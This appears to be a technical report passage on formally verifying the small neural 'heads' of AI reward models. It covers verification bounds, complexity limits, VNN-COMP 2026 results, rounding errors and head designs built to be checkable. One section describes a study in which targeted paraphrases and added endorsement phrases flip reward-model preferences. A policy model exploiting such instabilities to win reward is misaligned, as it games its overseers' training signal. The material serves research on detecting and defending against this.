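A reward head is also a small network on top of a transformer, so a developer could paraphrase a response, build a box around the resulting hidden states and verify the head on that box. The same two measures would apply. A report that a verifier succeeded on 90 percent of the boxes would mean little without the percentage of new paraphrases that fall inside them.

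These success rates do not carry over to reward heads. A head like GRM's has 1,024 units, eight times as many as these classifiers, and thousands of inputs instead of 30. Larger embedding models also made verification harder. Replacing Sentence-BERT with a 2.7-billion-parameter model lowered the best result for medical questions from 73 to 25 percent. The property is also different, because a stable preference involves two responses and so needs two boxes and two copies of the head. Finally, Sentence-BERT learned to place sentences with similar meanings close together, whereas a reward backbone learns to separate good responses from bad ones, even though the two may differ by a single digit.

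With thousands of inputs, a box is also a very loose fit. Seventeen paraphrases span at most 16 dimensions, but the box around them can extend in all 4,096. The tightest convex set is their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of their hidden states z₁, …, z₁₇:

z = Σ λⱼzⱼ, with λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ λⱼ = 1

Casadio and colleagues rejected convex hulls because listing their faces takes too long in many dimensions. A verifier that accepts linear constraints on its inputs doesn't need the faces. It can treat the 17 weights λⱼ as the inputs, and unit i then receives Σ λⱼ(wᵢ·zⱼ + bᵢ). This sum lies between the lowest and highest values that the paraphrases produce, so a unit that is on for all 17 paraphrases is on throughout the hull. In the toy example, the hull is the line segment between the two paraphrases. The highest score on it is 1.6, at (0.8, 0.7), so the limit of 1.7 holds.

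But a hull of 17 points has no volume in 4,096 dimensions, so an eighteenth paraphrase would almost certainly fall outside it. The developer would have to thicken the hull by letting each coordinate move by a further ε, and choosing ε brings back the trade-off between verifiability and generalisability.

### Recovering the text behind a vector

When a verifier returns a hidden state as a counterexample, we would like to know whether any text produces it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that if a model has smooth activations and its initial weights are random, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same hidden state at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same hidden state. At most one text therefore almost certainly produces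 the counterexample, but the theorem doesn't imply that any text does, or that any text produces a hidden state near it.

Their program, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once SIPIT has recovered the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed hidden state. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) report that SIPIT recovered 100 out of 100 ten-token prompts from GPT-2 small's last layer. Their own method, which searches over continuous vectors and chooses a token only at the end, recovered 97.5 percent of 200 prompts at its best setting.

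Both methods need the hidden state at every position, but a counterexample for a reward head is a single vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering text from only the last hidden state to future work. A developer could still search for text whose hidden state is close to the counterexample, then score that text with the full model. If the score violates the specification, the fault is real, however far the text's hidden state is from the original counterexample. If the search finds nothing, the fault may still exist.

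### Preferences that flip under paraphrase

The size of the set should depend on how far a change of wording can move a reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested this on response pairs that each reward model initially ranked correctly, taken from the human preference dataset Anthropic HH. The researchers used gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affected the score, and asked GPT-4o to reword those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the preference flipped, up to 15 times. In a second test, they added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, such as a statement that the response is safe.

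| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly at first, % | Flipped by paraphrase, % | Flipped by added phrases, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |

These percentages come from a deliberate search for flips, so ordinary paraphrases would flip fewer preferences. The models ranked only 53 to 64 percent of the original pairs correctly, which suggests that many of the margins were small. Some rewrites also changed the tone. In one example, a gentle reply about drinking became a breezier one that opened with "Wow", which a person might reasonably like less.

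Even so, the results show that preferences are often unstable under the kind of search that reinforcement learning performs. With a linear head, a preference can flip only if at least one hidden state moves by the largest safe shift or more. A set large enough to contain these paraphrases would contain real violations, so no verifier could prove the preference stable on it.

The paraphrases are also hard to detect from the raw hidden states. A small classifier using these states at layer 12 distinguished flipped pairs from the originals with only 51 to 56 percent accuracy. With features from a sparse autoencoder, its accuracy was 92 to 95 percent. For the Llama model, accuracy with these features fell from 94.6 to 72.5 percent when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o.

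### Extending the proof through the backbone

Verifying the backbone as well could extend proofs about the head to a chosen family of texts. The verifier would start with a set containing the input vectors of every text in the family, bound the possible outputs of each layer in turn, and finish with a set Z that must contain all the texts' hidden states. A proof about the head on Z would then cover every text in the family, although Z might also contain vectors that no text produces.

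Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small convolutional text classifiers. Let x be the input vectors of a sentence, joined end to end, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the vectors after each allowed single substitution. For up to δ substitutions, they use the convex hull of x and the points x + δ(pⱼ − x). With δ = 2, a sentence with substitutions 1 and 2 at different positions has the vector

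x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x) = ½[x + 2(p₁ − x)] + ½[x + 2(p₂ − x)]

This is the average of two corners, so it lies in the hull. The hull contains every combination, so they don't need to be listed, and interval arithmetic then bounds the classifier's output. Training the classifiers to have tight bounds made many more predictions provable, with little loss of accuracy.

The argument works because each word has a fixed vector, so substituting one word doesn't change the vectors of the others. This also holds for the vectors that enter a transformer, but not for its final hidden state, because attention has mixed all the tokens together by then. The hull is therefore a starting point for verifying a backbone, but it doesn't describe the hidden states a reward head receives.

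If the family is small, a developer can run the whole reward model on every text. Huang and colleagues count 2,951 ways to make up to three typos in one short sentence. Scoring them all would prove the property for those texts without any geometry. But a 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions.

Proofs of this kind also become trivial if the allowed changes are too large. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) used Marabou and another verifier, Neurify, to find the fewest words that must stay fixed to guarantee a classifier's prediction when the vectors of the other words may vary. For one ten-word film review, allowing changes of just 0.1 meant that all ten words had to stay fixed.

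### Why transformers have no linear regions

Three parts of a modern backbone break the polyhedral description. The first is attention, for which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the formula

softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are matrices computed from the tokens' vectors, and d_k is a fixed size. Each entry of QKᵀ is a dot product of two vectors that both depend on the text, so it is quadratic rather than linear. The softmax then applies exponentials and a division, and the result multiplies V, which also depends on the text.

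The second obstacle is normalization, which turns straight lines into curves. RMSNorm with scales of 1 sends (1, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1.41), but it sends their midpoint to (1, 1) instead of (0.71, 0.71), the midpoint of those outputs. The third is the activation function, since smooth functions such as SiLU have no linear pieces. Fixing which units are on and off therefore doesn't make the backbone affine.

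Verifiers can still bound each operation, but the bounds may be loose. Suppose attention averages two tokens with values 3 and 1, and each token's score can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the weights separately allows an output of 0.88 × 3 + 0.88 × 1 = 3.52, although no weighted average of 3 and 1 can exceed 3. The true maximum is 2.76, reached when the first score is 1 and the second is −1.

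In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) prove that the extreme output always occurs when every score is at either the minimum or the maximum of its range. Once the tokens are sorted by value, a verifier needs to check only about as many combinations as there are tokens. They also prove that no method that uses only the ranges of the scores can give a tighter bound. For a tighter bound, a verifier must track how the scores depend on one another and on the values. They tested the method on attention models that classify handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, another paper on bounding attention, appeared in November 2026.

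*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the general-purpose verifiers α,β-CROWN and PyRAT also support transformers. Model size is still a problem. Casadio and colleagues list two earlier methods that gave certain, rather than probabilistic, guarantees for transformers, both on models with around a million parameters. They put α,β-CROWN's limit for networks in general at tens of millions. An 8-billion-parameter backbone is hundreds of times larger than that limit, and the bounds can loosen further with every additional layer.

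Researchers have applied randomized smoothing to models with around a billion parameters. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, one can show statistically that no small change to the input can alter the vote. The studies that Casadio and colleagues list used 5,000 to 30,050 noisy copies and accepted error probabilities of 0.1 to 5 percent. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a developer who wanted it for a reward model would also have to use the noisy votes during reinforcement learning, which would take thousands of backbone runs per comparison.

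## Computational limits of exact checking

A reward head is far smaller than its backbone. GRM's head has about 4.2 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter transformer. Even so, exact checking of a head with one hidden layer can take exponential time in the worst case.

Running the head on a counterexample confirms it quickly, so deciding whether one exists is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Deciding whether no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which belongs to the class coNP. A problem is coNP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in coNP, where "fast" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. If P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no fast method can solve every case of a coNP-hard problem.

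Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, which is the shape of a reward head. Earlier proofs needed several outputs or an unlimited number of layers. The result holds for any input set that contains a ball, however small, so verification remains coNP-hard in the worst case even on a tiny box. In a head without biases, halving the input halves the score, so if any input has a positive score, every ball around zero also contains an input with a positive score.

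### A hard puzzle inside a small network

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a construction to show why exact checking is hard. Suppose a manager must pick k people, one from each of k departments, who all know each other. This is a version of the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

The network has one input per department, and every person gets a number. When a department's input equals the number of one of its members, the network adds a narrow spike of height 1. Three ReLU units produce a spike at the number m:

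8 ReLU(x − m + 1/8) − 16 ReLU(x − m) + 8 ReLU(x − m − 1/8)

The numbers come from a sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of people, and the network adds another spike of height 1 if those two know each other. With three departments, there are three spikes for people and three for pairs, so the output reaches 6 if a valid choice exists and never exceeds 5 otherwise. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an output exceeds its limit would also solve the puzzle quickly.

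Approximating the maximum is no easier. If we subtract 5 from the output, its maximum is 1 when a valid choice exists and at most 0 otherwise. A method guaranteed to estimate the maximum within any factor, however large, would still distinguish the two cases. A factor means little for a reward, because its zero point is arbitrary, but guaranteeing an error in points is no easier. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap between the two cases from 1 point to 1,000, so no fast method can be guaranteed to be within 10 points for every head. The upper bounds that verifiers compute are still valid, but they may be very loose.

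A program can decide in polynomial time whether a head with one hidden layer is convex, because it can examine each hyperplane separately. The maximum and the largest slope are harder to compute because they depend on which combinations of units can be on together. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the exact largest slope, called the Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard for such a head.

### How far a small number of inputs helps

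The hardness results above let the number of inputs grow. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n units, a program can list all the regions and check each one in time

n^(Ld) × (a polynomial in the size of the problem)

For a fixed number of inputs d and layers L, the maximum number of regions is polynomial in the width, but the exponent grows with d. In a wide head with one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies this maximum by about 4 with two inputs and by about a billion with 30.

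A better method might keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time like 2ᵈ × n². Such methods exist for some related problems. Froese, Grillo and Skutella give an algorithm that decides whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, so a wider layer adds relatively little work.

The puzzle rules this out for verification under standard assumptions, because k departments need only k inputs. One of these assumptions is the exponential time hypothesis, that 3-SAT, a basic problem of satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time in the number of variables. If it is true, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, and listing the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper proves this for one hidden layer. The extended version of September 2026 shows that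 verifying deeper networks falls into classes of problems believed to be harder still. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

### Faster linear programming leaves the number of regions unchanged

Inside one region the head is affine, so finding its highest score there takes one linear program. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) describes a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI released that month. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. This settles a famous open problem, but linear programs were already solvable in polynomial time. The new algorithm improves the guarantee for each region but does not reduce the number of regions.

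A box with 60 unstable units can meet 2⁶⁰ regions. A verifier solving a million linear programs per second would take about 36,500 years to check them all. A thousandfold speedup would let it handle only about ten more unstable units in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Relaxations such as the triangle avoid listing regions, but they lose precision. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large even if the relaxation treats all the units in a layer together. In their example, the first hidden layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the layer can produce. But any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0.

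This barrier does not apply to a head with one hidden layer. Only a linear function follows that layer, and a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on the set's convex hull, so a verifier that had the exact hull of the layer's outputs would get the exact bound. But the hardness result implies that no program can always produce a usable description of that hull quickly. Mao and colleagues also show that splitting the input set into enough convex pieces restores exactness, but the number of pieces then becomes a problem again.

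### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers cannot predict from worst-case theorems how long a particular query will take. The best recent measurements come from VNN-COMP 2026, in which Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on equal-cost cloud computers. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 percent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, but the two years' overall totals are not comparable because Kaulen and colleagues used 16 benchmarks in the 2025 main track and the 2026 organizers used 24.

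The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the benchmarks, followed by the sizes of two reward heads.

| Benchmark or head | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples found | Settled, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench (random functions) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100 |
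| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 84.4 |
| ViT (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80.0 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5 |
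| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100 |
| GRM's head | 4.2 million | 4,096 | not tested | not tested | – |
| INF-ORM's head | 67 million | 8,192 | not tested | not tested | – |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Five verifiers settled every TLL query, even though the largest TLL network has as many parameters as INF-ORM's head. That network has only two inputs, and many of its weights are zero. With two inputs, a program can cut each side of the input square into 100 parts and check the resulting 10,000 small squares one by one, but this is infeasible with thousands of inputs. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, also answered all 32 TLL queries correctly, although its "proved" answers are not proofs.

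The ViT networks have about 1/55 as many parameters as GRM's head, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries unresolved, partly because the networks use attention. The benchmark's designers had also removed images that a quick method could prove, as they did for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the results on all three reflect hard queries. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT queries. However, the designers had removed images with known counterexamples too, so a false proof would probably go undetected.

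SafeNLP, which uses Casadio and colleagues' sentence classifiers, is the benchmark most like a reward head. Each classifier has 128 units and 30 inputs, so it can have up to 2 × 10²⁹ regions over its whole input space. Yet α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries within the limit of 20 seconds per query, so the worst-case number of regions greatly overstates the difficulty here. But GRM's head has about 1,000 times as many parameters and 137 times as many inputs as these classifiers.

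The results on the SAT ReLU networks are also encouraging. Each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula in one hidden layer of up to about 700 units, much as the network above encodes a puzzle about departments. Four verifiers solved all 100 networks. The formulas have at most 100 variables, and a problem that is hard in general can be manageable at that size.

Results are less encouraging for the CORA networks, which are among the fully connected networks closest in size to GRM's head. They have seven hidden layers of 250 units, or 1,750 units in total. α,β-CROWN settled 84.4 percent of the queries, mostly by finding counterexamples. It found none for 53 queries and proved 25 of those, with an average time limit of 30 seconds. GRM's head has fewer units and only one hidden layer, so errors in the bounds can't build up from layer to layer, but it has more inputs.

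### Unstable units and the size of the checked set

VGGNet16 has the most parameters and inputs in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them allow only one pixel to change. The MalBeWare networks have about as many inputs as GRM's head, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 149 of their 150 queries. It looks for a counterexample, tries bound propagation and never splits. Bound propagation succeeds without splitting when few units are unstable, or when the limit in the specification is far from any score in the set.

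ReluSplitter, another benchmark, isolates the effect of unstable units. It rewrites a network so that more units are unstable but every output stays the same. A simple identity shows how this is possible. If a unit is on throughout the box and receives s, its output is s, and

s = ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) + t

for any number t. If t lies inside the range of s, a stable unit has become two unstable ones. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 queries, but PyRAT settled 78 percent and SuperSimple 43 percent.

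The number of unstable units in a head depends on the size of the box and the number of inputs, d. By the test given earlier, unit i is unstable on a box with center c and half-width ε when |wᵢ·c + bᵢ| < ε‖wᵢ‖₁. If the weights are random, the left side typically grows like √d, while the right side grows like d. A wider hidden state therefore makes more units unstable at the same ε.

The next table gives the estimated number of unstable units in a head with 1,024 units. The estimates assume random, normally distributed weights, no biases and hidden-state coordinates with a root-mean-square size of 1.

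| ε | Unstable units with 30 inputs | Unstable units with 4,096 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 36 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 177 | 1,013 |

With 4,096 inputs, letting each coordinate move by 1 percent of its typical size makes about 400 units unstable, which allows up to 2⁴⁰⁰ regions. These numbers will differ for a trained head.

The number of regions an exact check may have to cover depends on the dimension of the checked set, which can be much lower than that of the hidden state. A line segment between two responses meets at most 1,025 regions of this head, so 1,025 linear programs are enough to answer any query about the segment. The 16-dimensional hull of 17 paraphrases can meet about 6 × 10³⁴ regions, which is too many to list but far fewer than in the full space.

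Verifiers could still handle questions about two networks at once when the networks were the size of ACAS Xu. The competition's second track included 50 queries about pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50, PyRAT settled 40 and Vibecheck settled 38. In another 50 queries, about monotonicity, four verifiers found a counterexample every time.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

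The theorems and the usual encodings treat a head as a function of real numbers, but computers round their results. Developers often run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 4 and 8, its numbers are 0.03125 apart. Scores of 4.96 and 4.97 both become 4.96875, so a head proven to score one response 0.01 points higher than another would give both the same score.

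Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Hardware often keeps running totals in 32 bits, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Rounding in the backbone is less of a problem for a proof, because the proof still holds if the rounded hidden state lies in the checked set. But rounding can push a hidden state slightly outside that set. The cap from RMSNorm assumes that the normalized vector has length at most √d, and rounding its coordinates to bfloat16 can lengthen it by about 0.4 percent.

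A developer can allow for these errors by proving a slightly stronger property. If rounding changes the head's score by at most η anywhere in the set, proving that the exact score is at most c − η guarantees that the computed score is at most c. A preference needs an exact margin above 2η, because both scores can be off by up to η. The value of η has to come from an analysis of the deployed program, including its number format and order of operations.

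Verifiers also round their calculations. For example, α,β-CROWN works in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Exact certificates, such as those Gokavarapu proposes, protect against rounding in the verifier, but they still describe the head in real arithmetic.

Such differences can make two verifiers disagree about a borderline property. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged false. Suppose a specification forbids toy rewards of 2.00005 or more. The property holds because the maximum is 2. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the point (1, 0.5), which scores 2, would count as a counterexample, and the organizers might have to accept both it and the proof as correct.

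In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They then ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct and could refute another tool's proof. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not refute another tool's proof. Fixing the software environment makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on it because the run uses rounded arithmetic.

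Some tools still often give wrong answers. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties for incorrect or invalid answers and nnenum received 54, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT received none. The results do not show how many penalties came from rounding errors and how many from ordinary bugs. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. In the long term, the organizers aim to require a checkable proof with every UNSAT answer.

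## Reward networks built or sized so that they can be checked

The amount of computation needed for exact checking depends on the number of inputs and unstable units, and a developer has some control over both. Some reward networks are small enough to verify from input to output. With a language model, the developer can instead restrict the form of the head to make certain proofs easy, though this usually limits what the head can express.

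### Reward networks for simulated robots

Before reward models scored text, researchers used them to train simulated robots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of 1.5-second video clips and asked which behavior was better. For the robot tasks, the reward network trained on these choices had two layers of 64 units and no backbone, and its inputs described the robot's physical state. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true rewards.

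The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. For an input s, a leaky ReLU equals 0.01s + 0.99 ReLU(s), so the network is still piecewise linear and ReLU verifiers can handle it. It has 128 units, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN settled every competition query on the ACAS Xu networks. The robot networks may have more inputs, though, which would make them harder to verify.

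The inputs have physical meanings, so the instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their human judges are almost specifications. The "cheetah" robot should move to the right as fast as possible, so its reward should never fall when its forward speed rises. For the "hopper", moving right comes first and height only breaks ties. A verifier could check that whenever two states differ in forward speed by more than some margin, the faster one scores higher, whatever the heights of the two states.

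However, the judges compared whole clips, and the model adds up the rewards of the steps in each clip. An exact check on two clips of 60 steps would need 120 copies of the network. It is easier to prove the stronger claim that every state in a set A has a higher reward than every state in a set B. Any clip made of A states then has a higher total reward than any clip of the same length made of B states.

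The true reward in these tasks is a known second-degree polynomial, so a verifier could also measure how much the learned reward differs from it. But a difference isn't always a fault. Robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded the steps that lead to success.

Similar networks are still in use. The reward model in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has three layers of 256 leaky ReLUs and a tanh at the output, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Because tanh always increases, a verifier can ignore it when checking which of two states scores higher. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that score each step separately as the most common reward models in this field, and one of its baselines has the same layers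 as the *B-Pref* model.

*PrefMoE* uses a transformer that reads a sequence of steps. A network that scores each step separately can rate a burst of speed highly even if the robot then falls over. *PrefMoE* had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, so the most accurate robot reward models may also be becoming impractical to verify exactly.

### Verified networks in control theory

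Control engineers already verify networks that, like reward models, give each state a single number. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If a system's energy keeps falling until it reaches its resting point, the system must settle there. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) and the resting point is 0. A function V proves that the system settles if

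V(0) = 0, and for every other x nearby, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0

The last condition is that V falls as the system moves. For a system with f(x) = −x, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, meets all three conditions. To the right of 0, the network's slope is 1 and the state moves left, so V falls. V also falls to the left of 0, where the slope is −1 and the state moves right.

*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) checks these conditions for networks with one hidden layer, the same shape as a ReLU reward head. The program uses Xu and colleagues' method to list the linear regions in a bounded area. V is affine in each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and the program can check that V is positive by evaluating only the corners. To check that V falls, it searches each region for the largest value of ∇V·f. ∇V is constant in each region, but f can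 be any smooth function, so this step needs a general-purpose optimizer.

In tests on several benchmarks, the program was significantly faster than state-of-the-art verifiers. However, the optimizer works from sampled points and is guaranteed to find the maximum only as the number of samples approaches infinity, so a "verified" result is not quite a proof. Wayment and colleagues plan to look at formal methods for the optimization step. Checking corners is also practical only with few inputs, since a box in 4,096 dimensions has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners.

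A barrier function is another such network. It separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the proof must show that the system never crosses from the safe side to the unsafe side. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) finds one linear region on the border, moves from each region to its neighbors along the border, and solves a small problem in each. *SEEV* (2024) also lists regions, and separately checks the surfaces where they meet, because the gradient jumps there.

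Such proofs do not require linear regions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verifies networks with tanh units, which have no linear pieces, by bounding them on small parts of the state space. It reports large gains over solver-based methods and handles much larger networks. A reward head with SiLU units, which performed best in *BaseReward*, could be checked similarly.

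α,β-CROWN can check these conditions too. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, point out that many control specifications come down to the sign of one number over a set of states. For a system that moves in steps, V must be lower at the next state than at the current one. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a technique that the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025 can cut the running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half.

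The step-by-step condition compares one network's outputs on two inputs, as a preference does. But the system's equations determine the second input from the first, so the engineer doesn't have to choose which pairs to compare. A theorem also guarantees that the system is stable if the conditions hold. Reward models have neither advantage, because no equation turns a response into a better one and no theorem guarantees that a policy will behave well if its reward has a particular shape.

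### Monotone heads

A head with no negative weights can never lower the score when an input rises, so it needs no verification for monotonicity. But Liu and colleagues note that such a ReLU network is always convex, meaning that its slope never decreases along a straight line. If raising accuracy from 0 to 0.5 adds one point, raising it from 0.5 to 1 must add at least one more. The network therefore cannot represent diminishing returns, and Liu and colleagues report that such networks do not perform well in practice.

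With one hidden layer, the weaker sign test described earlier is enough to ensure that the output never decreases as an input increases. The test requires that no product vᵢwᵢⱼ be negative, so both weights in a product can be negative. For example, the unit −ReLU(1 − x) has two negative weights, and its output rises until x = 1 and then stays constant.

Even this rule excludes some reasonable rewards, such as one that is flat at first, then rises, then is flat again. For a single input x, units with positive input weights are on when x is very large, and units with negative input weights are on when x is very negative. The slope is the sum of the products for the units that are on. If it is zero at both ends, every product must be zero, so the reward can't rise in between.

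Liu and colleagues leave the weights unrestricted and penalize negative slopes at 1,024 randomly chosen inputs in each training step. After training, they run the mixed-integer check, and if it fails, they increase the penalty and train again. On 27 test functions of two inputs, their networks fitted better on average than networks with non-negative weights. However, the check must be run after every round of training and can be slow for a wide head.

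A monotonicity constraint can improve a network's results if the quantity being estimated is in fact monotone. In *Semantic-aware Transmission Scheduling*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate the long-term value of decisions about which wireless sensors should transmit. They first proved that the correct value can't rise as a sensor's last report gets older, then built that rule into the network. Their methods performed 30 percent better than the benchmark algorithms. The coordinates of a hidden state have no known monotone relationship to reward, so monotone designs suit heads whose inputs are named attributes.

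### A concave head

A different restriction on the weights makes the highest reward easy to compute. The argument below is a derivation, not a published experiment, so it comes with no accuracy figures. Let the head be a linear term minus non-negative multiples of ReLUs:

g(z) = w·z + c − Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·z + bᵢ), with every vᵢ ≥ 0

Each ReLU term is convex, so subtracting it leaves a concave function, one whose slope can only stay the same or decrease along a straight line. To find its maximum over a polytope Z, replace each ReLU with a variable tᵢ:

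maximize w·z + c − Σ vᵢtᵢ
subject to z in Z, tᵢ ≥ wᵢ·z + bᵢ and tᵢ ≥ 0

The constraints allow tᵢ to be larger than the ReLU's true output, but a larger tᵢ only lowers the objective. At the maximum, tᵢ can therefore equal ReLU(wᵢ·z + bᵢ), and the answer is exact. The problem is a single linear program with no binary variables, even if all 1,024 units are unstable.

For example, take a reward that rises with length up to 0.6 and then falls:

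r = 2x₁ + x₂ − 3 ReLU(x₂ − 0.6)

The reward 2x₁ + x₂ − 3t, where t = max(0, x₂ − 0.6), has a maximum of 2.6 on the unit square, at (1, 0.6). Adding 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ − t ≤ 0.6) and 2 × (−t ≤ 0) gives 2x₁ + x₂ − 3t ≤ 2.6, which proves the upper bound without splitting into cases.

The same reasoning gives a cap on the reward for every text. A final RMSNorm step, before its learned scaling, puts every vector inside a ball of radius √d. Maximizing a concave function over a ball is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

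Finding the lowest value of a concave function over a box is harder than finding the highest, and is NP-hard in general. Over the convex hull of a list of points, though, the lowest value is always at one of the points, so a preference between two responses can be checked exactly. With 17 paraphrases of each response, for example, the check takes the lowest score among the better response's paraphrases and solves one linear program for the highest score in the other response's hull. The preference holds for every pair of points in the two hulls if and only if the better response's lowest score is larger than the other's highest. Adding a margin around the hulls to cover new paraphrases would make the minimization hard again, although the head's steepness still gives a quick bound.

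The drawback is that a concave reward can't dip between the hidden states of two good responses. For a borderline request, a full answer and a clear refusal might both be better than a vague half-answer. If the half-answer's hidden state lies midway between the other two, a concave head must score it at least as high as the average of their scores.

A developer could relax the restriction by adding k units that raise the score. Once each of these units is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is concave, so finding the exact maximum takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, or 1,024 for ten units.

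### Few inputs, stable units and limited slopes

A head can first compute a linear score for each of a few named attributes, such as accuracy, safety and length, and then combine the scores with a small ReLU network. With five attributes and 16 units, the combining network has at most 6,885 regions, so a program can check all of them. If the backbone ends with RMSNorm, each linear score also has bounds that hold for every text. These bounds define a box of possible scores, and a proof on that box covers every text. However, the head cannot use any information that the attributes leave out.

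**Stable units.** Training can discourage units from switching near the training responses. For a box with center c that extends ε in each coordinate, a suitable penalty is

Σ max(0, ε‖wᵢ‖₁ − |wᵢ·c + bᵢ|)

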